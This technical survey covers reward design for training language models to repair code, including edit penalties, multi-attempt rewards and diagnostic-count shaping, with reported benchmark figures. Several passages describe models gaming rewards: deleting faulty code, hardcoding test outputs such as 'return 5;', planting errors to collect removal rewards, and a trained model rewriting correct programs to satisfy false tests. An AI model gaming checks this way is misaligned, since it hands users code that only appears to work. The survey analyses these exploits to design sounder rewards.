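Nobody appears to have trained a program-writing model on repair distance, with or without tests, so the idea remains a proposal. Researchers have used edit counts to train models that repair programs, rewarding successful repairs and penalizing edits.

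### Charging a repairer for its edits

A repairer starts from a program that someone else supplies, so it can't reduce the number of edits by writing something simpler in the first place. It may still delete the faulty code unless the trainer prevents that.

Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, built RLAssist, an agent that repairs students' C programs. It starts with a cursor on the first token and can move it one token to the right or down to the next line. It can also insert or delete a punctuation mark at the cursor, or make one of four replacements, such as a comma for a semicolon. An attempt ends when the program compiles, when the cursor passes the last token, or after 100 steps. The rewards and penalties are:

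| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| each step | −0.005 |
| each edit, on top of the step penalty | −0.025 |
| an edit that fixes at least one error | +0.045 |
| the program compiles | +1 |

An edit that fixes one of several errors receives only 0.015 after the penalties, so most of the reward comes from getting the program to compile. The agent can't make the program compile by deleting a faulty statement, because it can delete only semicolons, commas, full stops, parentheses and braces. The system also rejects any edit that adds errors.

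Gupta and colleagues tested RLAssist on 6,975 faulty student programs. It got 26.6% of them to compile and removed 39.7% of the 16,766 error messages. DeepFix, an earlier tool that learned from pairs of faulty and corrected programs, achieved 23.3% and 30.8%. RLAssist can make only a small set of edits, so it can't, for example, declare a missing variable. The researchers counted a program as fixed once it compiled, so the results don't show how many of the repaired programs did what they were meant to do.

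The edit penalty could stop the agent from learning. In the main experiment, RLAssist followed demonstrations of correct repairs for a tenth of the training programs. Without these demonstrations, it made no progress in 1.5 million attempts and tried only about five edits in each. An untrained agent's edits rarely help, so at first it does best by making few. When Gupta and colleagues set the edit penalty to zero, the agent learned without demonstrations to clear nearly 70% of the error messages in the training programs, and eventually 76%.

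Modern language models usually repair a program by writing out a new version, which makes large changes easy. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to repair code in Python and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They created training examples by having a model insert bugs into correct programs, and they required repairs to pass tests. With plain GRPO and a pass/fail reward, the models repaired more programs as training went on, but they also made larger edits. By the end, the number of line edits exceeded 60% of the number of lines in the faulty program.

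Their method, PRepair, adds a charge for edits. If $D$ is the number of line edits divided by the length of the faulty program, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{D - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right) & \text{if the repair passes} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover the successful repairs in the same group. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the maximum penalty. The penalty applies only when enough of the group passes, so that it doesn't discourage edits on programs the model still can't fix reliably. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Python, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the threshold was 80% of the group.

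GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so even a penalty of at most 0.05 can affect training. If all eight repairs in a group pass, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, so it alone determines which repairs become more likely.

To measure the effect, Ke and colleagues introduced a stricter success rate, which counts a repair only if it passes the tests and makes no more line edits than the known fix. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of repairs that passed, and the second is the percentage that also met this limit:

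| Model size and language | Before training | Plain GRPO | PRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Python | 53.78 / 33.72 | 80.52 / 34.27 | 79.05 / 67.96 |
| 7 billion, Python | 86.28 / 60.67 | 89.82 / 47.44 | 91.19 / 81.62 |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 45.91 / 34.08 | 47.90 / 18.55 | 52.64 / 37.40 |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 57.36 / 36.70 | 68.37 / 8.49 | 68.66 / 68.11 |

The last row shows the largest difference. Plain GRPO raised the larger model's pass rate on Verilog by 11 points, but the share of repairs within the limit fell from 37% to 8%. PRepair reached the same pass rate, and almost all its successful repairs were within the limit.

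PRepair had a lower pass rate than plain GRPO only with the smaller model in Python, where the gap was 1.47 points. The gap grew when that model had ten attempts at each program. It repaired 81.09% of the programs at least once after PRepair, compared with 88.43% after plain GRPO and 86.48% before any training. The edit penalty may have made its attempts too similar. When Ke and colleagues increased the penalty by raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.25, the larger model's pass rate in Python fell from 91.19% to 88.78%.

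*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested PRepair's reward on newer models and found a greater loss of correctness in the two smaller ones. Compared with plain GRPO, the reward lowered the pass rate from 55.1% to 53.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 63.9% to 59.3% for one with 9 billion, but raised it from 76.3% to 77.3% for one with 27 billion. The paper attributes the losses to a weak link between small edits and correct ones. Before training, the correlation between making fewer edits and passing the tests was only about 0.13 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

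Their own reward depends on whether each edit was necessary. For each bug, the trainer takes the known fix, swaps in the model's edit for that bug and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the lines that the repair needed, and unnecessary lines lower its score. The pass rates were 55.3%, 62.5% and 79.3%, close to plain GRPO's or better, while the average repair shrank from between 8 and 14 edited lines to about 3. This method requires a known fix for every program and many more test runs, while PRepair's reward needs only the tests.

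If the penalty for extra edits is too large, a successful repair can get a lower reward than a failed one. With PRepair's settings, a successful repair gets at least 0.95, however large it is. Zhu and colleagues instead gave −0.2 for a failed repair and $0.1 - e$ for a successful one, where $e$ is the share of the code it changed beyond what the known fix required. A successful repair with $e = 0.35$ therefore gets −0.25, which is less than a failed repair gets.

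The penalty for edits did no visible harm in their experiment. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it repaired 78.2% of the test programs, compared with 73.5% for one trained on correctness alone. But the inserted errors all had small fixes, so repairing them rarely required a large change. Zhu and colleagues also tried the model on real bugs from Java projects. Its successful repairs shrank from an average of 51.9 token edits to 35.3, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. With so few successes, it is hard to tell whether the penalty discourages a model from attempting bugs that need a large repair.

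## Training models to repair failing programs

In repair training, the prompt contains the task, a failing program, and its diagnostics or failed tests, and the model tries again. Suppose the fifty-line exam-marks program lacks a semicolon on line 41. Given the program and the message "';' expected", the model can write the same program with the semicolon added. If that earns a reward, training makes such repairs more likely, which single-attempt training can't do directly.

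Some systems, such as RLAssist, give the model a failing program to repair. In others, the model also writes the first program, so it can raise its score by repairing errors or by avoiding them. The reward affects which one it learns.

### One reward for two attempts

Suppose the model has two attempts and earns 1 if either program compiles. If the first compiles with probability $p$, and the model repairs a failing program with probability $q$, the average reward is

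$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

A correct first attempt and a successful repair earn the same. If each line is 98% reliable, five-line programs compile 90% of the time and fifty-line programs 36%, so with one attempt the short ones earn 0.54 more on average. If the model can repair 90% of failures at either length, the averages become 0.99 and 0.94. In general, the advantage of short programs is

$$(1-q)\,(p_{\text{short}} - p_{\text{long}})$$

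The incentive to write short programs shrinks as the model gets better at repair, and it disappears if every repair succeeds. But a model that can't repair anything yet has the full incentive. If it learns to write short programs before it learns to repair, it will have few failing programs left to practise on.

A charge for the second attempt brings back some of the incentive to avoid errors. With a charge of $c$, the advantage of short programs becomes

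$$(1-q+c)\,(p_{\text{short}} - p_{\text{long}})$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, a model gets 0.16 more reward by writing five lines, three times the difference without the charge. Even a model that repaired every failing program would get 0.11 more. Discounting later rewards has a similar effect.

Penalizing extra attempts can still be sensible, since they take time and computation. If the reward depends on good tests, the penalty mainly encourages the model to get the task right the first time, because a program that prints "Average: 0" fails the tests on any attempt. The penalty is more harmful when the reward only requires the program to compile, because such a program can then earn the reward.

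Even without a penalty, a compile-only reward is the same whether the model deletes line 41 or repairs it. The systems described below that train on whole programs therefore use tests.

### Better repairs or better first attempts?

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to solve competitive programming problems in Python. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After each failure, it received the results of a few public tests, including the expected output or the error message. The reward at the end was +1 if the last program passed all the public and private tests, and −1 otherwise. The reward was not discounted, so a correct third attempt earned as much as a correct first one.

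The only deduction was 0.2 for a response without valid code. Gehring and colleagues added it because early versions of the model sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last. An invalid first attempt followed by a correct program therefore earned 0.8 in total, while a valid program with the wrong output lost nothing. They also changed the KL penalty to use the average log-probability per token instead of the total for the response, because the total could favour shorter answers, especially before the last attempt.

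To find out where the improvement came from, they compared three attempts with feedback to three independent attempts. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved before and after training:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11.8 → 9.7 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
| 70 billion | 26.2 → 30.3 | 27.4 → 40.1 |

The smaller model got worse at independent attempts, so its gain came entirely from conversations with feedback. The larger model improved at both, but by about three times as much with feedback.

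Other ways of training the smaller model did less well. All these versions had up to three attempts when tested:

| Training | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| the same, plus a separate repair model | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| three attempts, told only to try again | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| *RLEF* | 17.2% | 16.0% |

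Practice at making three attempts hardly helped on the test problems unless the model also saw what had gone wrong.

Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models feedback from an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, so they had been using the content of the feedback. But the chance of at least one success in ten conversations fell only slightly. Before training, the models had often resubmitted the same program. After training, they were apparently also trying a variety of solutions, some of which worked regardless of the feedback.

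This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use feedback, but weaker evidence about whether it teaches the model to preserve the original program. A complete rewrite that passed the tests earned the same reward as a one-character repair, and the trained models made larger changes between attempts than the untrained ones did.

van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, tested whether practice at repair also improves first attempts. He used a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters and built its training examples from its own work:

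1. The model writes a program. If it passes the tests, the trainer keeps it as an example.
2. If it fails, the model sees the program with some feedback and tries once more.
3. The trainer keeps a successful repair, together with the failing program and the feedback. If the repair fails too, the trainer uses the reference solution in its place.
4. The trainer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on these examples, and the new model repeats the process.

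One version received error messages or the program's wrong output, and another was told only that the code was wrong. These are the percentages of MBPP problems they solved, compared with a model trained in the same way but without repairs:

| Training | One attempt | One attempt and one repair | Two independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repairs | 10.8% | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| repairs, told only that the code is wrong | 13.5% | 18.8% | 19.9% |
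| repairs, with details of the failure | 13.3% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

Repair practice improved first attempts by about two and a half points and second attempts by much more. Even so, two independent attempts still solved slightly more problems than one attempt followed by a repair. The details of the failure made no visible difference, perhaps because the model was too small to use them.

On the harder APPS problems, including repairs in training lowered the share solved on the first try from 0.28% to 0.19%. Both figures are tiny, and van der Vleuten trained only two models of each kind, so I wouldn't read much into the difference.

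### Starting again instead of repairing

A model can also ignore the failing program and write a new one on its second attempt. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) built a training method, μCode, on this possibility in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*. They call code generation "one-step recoverable" because the model can produce a correct program on its next attempt, whatever it has written so far. The trainer can therefore score each program separately instead of working out how early attempts affected later ones.

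μCode lets the model make up to three attempts at each problem, with test results in between. It then trains a verifier, a second model that scores a program from the problem and the code alone. For each problem, the trainer picks the program with the highest score and fine-tunes the model to write it in response to every conversation about that problem. If one conversation contains a missing bracket and another contains the wrong algorithm, the target is the same program in both.

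This teaches the model to reach a good answer from any starting point, but the answer doesn't have to resemble the failing program. If the exam-marks program lacks only a semicolon, the target might be a completely different solution. It still counts as a repair if it works, but it wouldn't suit a programmer who wanted the other 49 lines left unchanged.

The results were mixed. These are the percentages of problems solved with up to three attempts, before and after training:

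| Model | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 38.9 → 37.9 | 29.3 → 35.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 58.9 → 62.3 | 60.4 → 57.9 |

Scores were higher when the model wrote five candidates per attempt and the system chose among them using public tests and the verifier. In that setting, the smaller μCode model also improved more between attempts than the models it was compared with. But no experiment gave the models irrelevant feedback, so the improvement could come from having more chances as well as from using the test results.

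*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also scores one program at a time, but replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. It uses stored conversations in which a model made up to three attempts, cut off at different points. The model being trained writes only the next program, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that this program passes. Failures already in the conversation do not reduce the reward.

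On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B trained this way solved 26.8% of problems at the first attempt and 34.9% by the fourth. The same base model trained with VeRPO, whose reward for full success shrinks with each extra attempt, went from 29.1% to 33.1%. A better first attempt and less improvement afterwards are what we would expect from a reward that penalizes extra attempts. However, the two models had different training data, and a third model, trained with ordinary GRPO, improved even less, from 28.4% to 30.5%.

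Training on feedback can also make a model rely on it too much. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that a correct program would fail both. The trained Qwen model's success rate fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over repeated attempts as it changed correct programs to pass the false tests. A language model judge found 855 such changes, compared with 229 before training. When the researchers added false feedback to the training data, the number of such changes fell to 85, and the success rate rose to 50.5% over repeated attempts.

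A compiler's pass/fail result can't be false in this way, since code compiles only if the compiler accepts it. But its error messages can point to the wrong line, and a model that relies on them completely may change correct code there.

### Fixing one test without breaking others

*FixAudit* prevents the model from choosing an easy first program. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without further training, to write the first program, then trained a "Fixer" to repair it. The Fixer receives the problem, the program and one public test that the program fails. Its reward is 1 if the new program passes that test and every test the old one passed, and 0 otherwise.

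The `absVal` that returns −5 for 5 gives the right answer for 0. A repair that always returns 5 would fix the test for 5 but break the test for 0, so it would receive no reward. Changing `x > 0` back to `x < 0` receives a reward of 1.

The rule gives much less protection to a program that doesn't compile, because such a program passes no tests that a repair could break. If `absVal` lacks a parenthesis and the Fixer receives the test for 5, replacing the whole body with `return 5;` earns a reward of 1, the same as adding the parenthesis.

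Later training makes this trick less rewarding. The researchers train an "Auditor" to read the repaired program and write a test that exposes a remaining bug. The Fixer then tries again with that test as a hint and earns 0.1 for each additional hidden test that passes, up to 1, plus another 1 if all of them pass. Breaking a test that passed before still reduces the reward to 0. The Fixer doesn't have to pass the Auditor's test, because about a quarter of the Auditor's tests that the researchers could check had the wrong expected output.

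Averaged over four benchmarks, the results were:

| System, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| one attempt, no extra training | 13.41% |
| prompted to repair, no extra training | 14.62% |
| *FixAudit*, after one round | 30.04% |
| *FixAudit*, after five rounds | 34.66% |
| *FixAudit* with only the first stage of Fixer training | 26.26% |

The untrained model wrote the first programs, so better first attempts can't explain these gains. The gains are therefore clearer evidence of learning from failing programs than a rise in the overall success rate of a model that writes both the first program and the repair. The Fixer may still have learned to write better programs from scratch, since none of the comparisons hid the failing program from it. Tang and colleagues also didn't train a version without the rule against breaking tests, so the rule's contribution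 is unknown.

### Paying for each error removed

Where there are no tests, a trainer might reward the model for reducing the number of diagnostics. The model can exploit this reward if it earns a point for each error it removes and loses none for each error it adds. Given a program with two errors, it can add three more, remove them, and collect 3 points for a program that hasn't changed, or 30 points if it does this ten times.

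Charging for new errors closes this loop. Let $D_t$ be the number of diagnostics after edit $t$, and let the reward for that edit be $D_{t-1} - D_t$. Adding three errors then costs 3 and removing them earns 3. Over a whole series of $T$ edits, the total is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Every count in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total depends only on the first and last counts, so a loop that ends where it started earns 0.

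This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Here the potential is minus the number of diagnostics and $\gamma$ is 1.

The calculation assumes that someone else supplied the first program. If the model writes it and the rewards begin with the first edit, the model can plant three errors in its draft and earn a reward of 3 by removing them. To prevent this, the trainer can start the rewards from an empty page with a potential of 0, so that writing a draft with $D_0$ errors earns a reward of $-D_0$. The total reward is then $-D_T$, however many errors the model made along the way.

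Deleting code still pays, though. Removing a call to a missing method lowers the count by one, just as writing the method does.

One solution is to set the potential to 0 when the attempt ends, whatever program the model has reached. The total shaping reward is then $D_0$ for every series of edits. The shaping reward can still guide the model along the way, but it no longer favours one final program over another, so training also needs a separate reward for the final program, such as one for passing tests.

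A good edit can also raise the error count, because `javac` reports some errors only after others are fixed. If adding a missing semicolon reveals twenty type errors, the count goes from 1 to 20 and the edit loses 19 points. A model that goes on to fix the type errors gets those points back, but training on a single edit at a time would teach the model not to add the semicolon.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, which first appeared in 2025 and has a revision from May 2026, proposes a shaped reward of this kind, called RLCSF. It uses a language server, the program that shows errors and definitions in a code editor. Without a discount, and with the weights used in the paper's examples, the reward for each step is

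$$0.5\,d + 0.4\,s + 0.1\,a - 0.5\,e$$

Here $d$ is the fall in the number of diagnostics, $s$ is the rise in a score for whether an edit is safe to apply, and $a$ is the rise in the system's confidence that it has located the code to change. The last term, $e$, is 1 if a tool reports an error, such as a conflict between edits, and 0 otherwise. In one example, an edit reduces the diagnostics from 5 to 2, becomes safe to apply, and raises the location confidence from 0.70 to 0.94. Its reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

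RLCSF compares diagnostic counts only when both cover the same part of the project. Otherwise a model could lower the count by checking fewer files. The penalty for tool errors isn't part of the potential, so it doesn't cancel over a loop. The paper acknowledges that this penalty may change which policy is best.

The paper proves that a step without a tool error never receives a negative reward if it makes no measure worse. It reports no training results, so it is still unknown whether the reward improves a model or how often a model trained on it would delete code.

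### Using compiler messages without repair training

Models can often use diagnostics without any special training. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, 16 models wrote C programs for 699 tasks. When a program failed to compile, the model received the code and the error message from gcc, a standard C compiler, and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The compile rate rose for every model:

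| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts with gcc |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 84.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% |

Qwen's rise of 79.4 points is the largest, but much of it may not come from repair. Its second attempts differed from its first by an average of 338 lines and shared almost no text with them. Many of its first answers probably contained no usable program, which also counted as a failure to compile. Phi-4 changed only about four lines on average, which looks much more like fixing individual mistakes.

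The comparison gives one side five attempts and the other side one. Some programs would have compiled after a few independent attempts, so we can't tell how much the compiler messages helped without testing repeated attempts that don't use them. The content of the messages does seem to matter, however. On the tasks with the largest gains, syntax errors fell by about 75% and undefined references by 87%, while problems for which gcc's messages are less clear, such as code in the wrong language, fell by 44%.

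The researchers had no automatic tests of what the programs did. They checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number of correct programs rose from 12 to 16 and the number of incorrect ones fell from 26 to 14, so most of the improvement was an increase in partly correct programs.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gave six models two rounds of error feedback on problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, and tested whether their programs worked. The feedback consistently made the programs more correct. The gain can be small, though. The 7-billion-parameter model that *FixAudit* started from improved by only 1.21 points when prompted to repair its programs. A missing semicolon is easier to repair from a compiler message than a wrong algorithm is from a failed test, because the compiler message usually identifies what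 is missing, while the test shows only that the answer is wrong.
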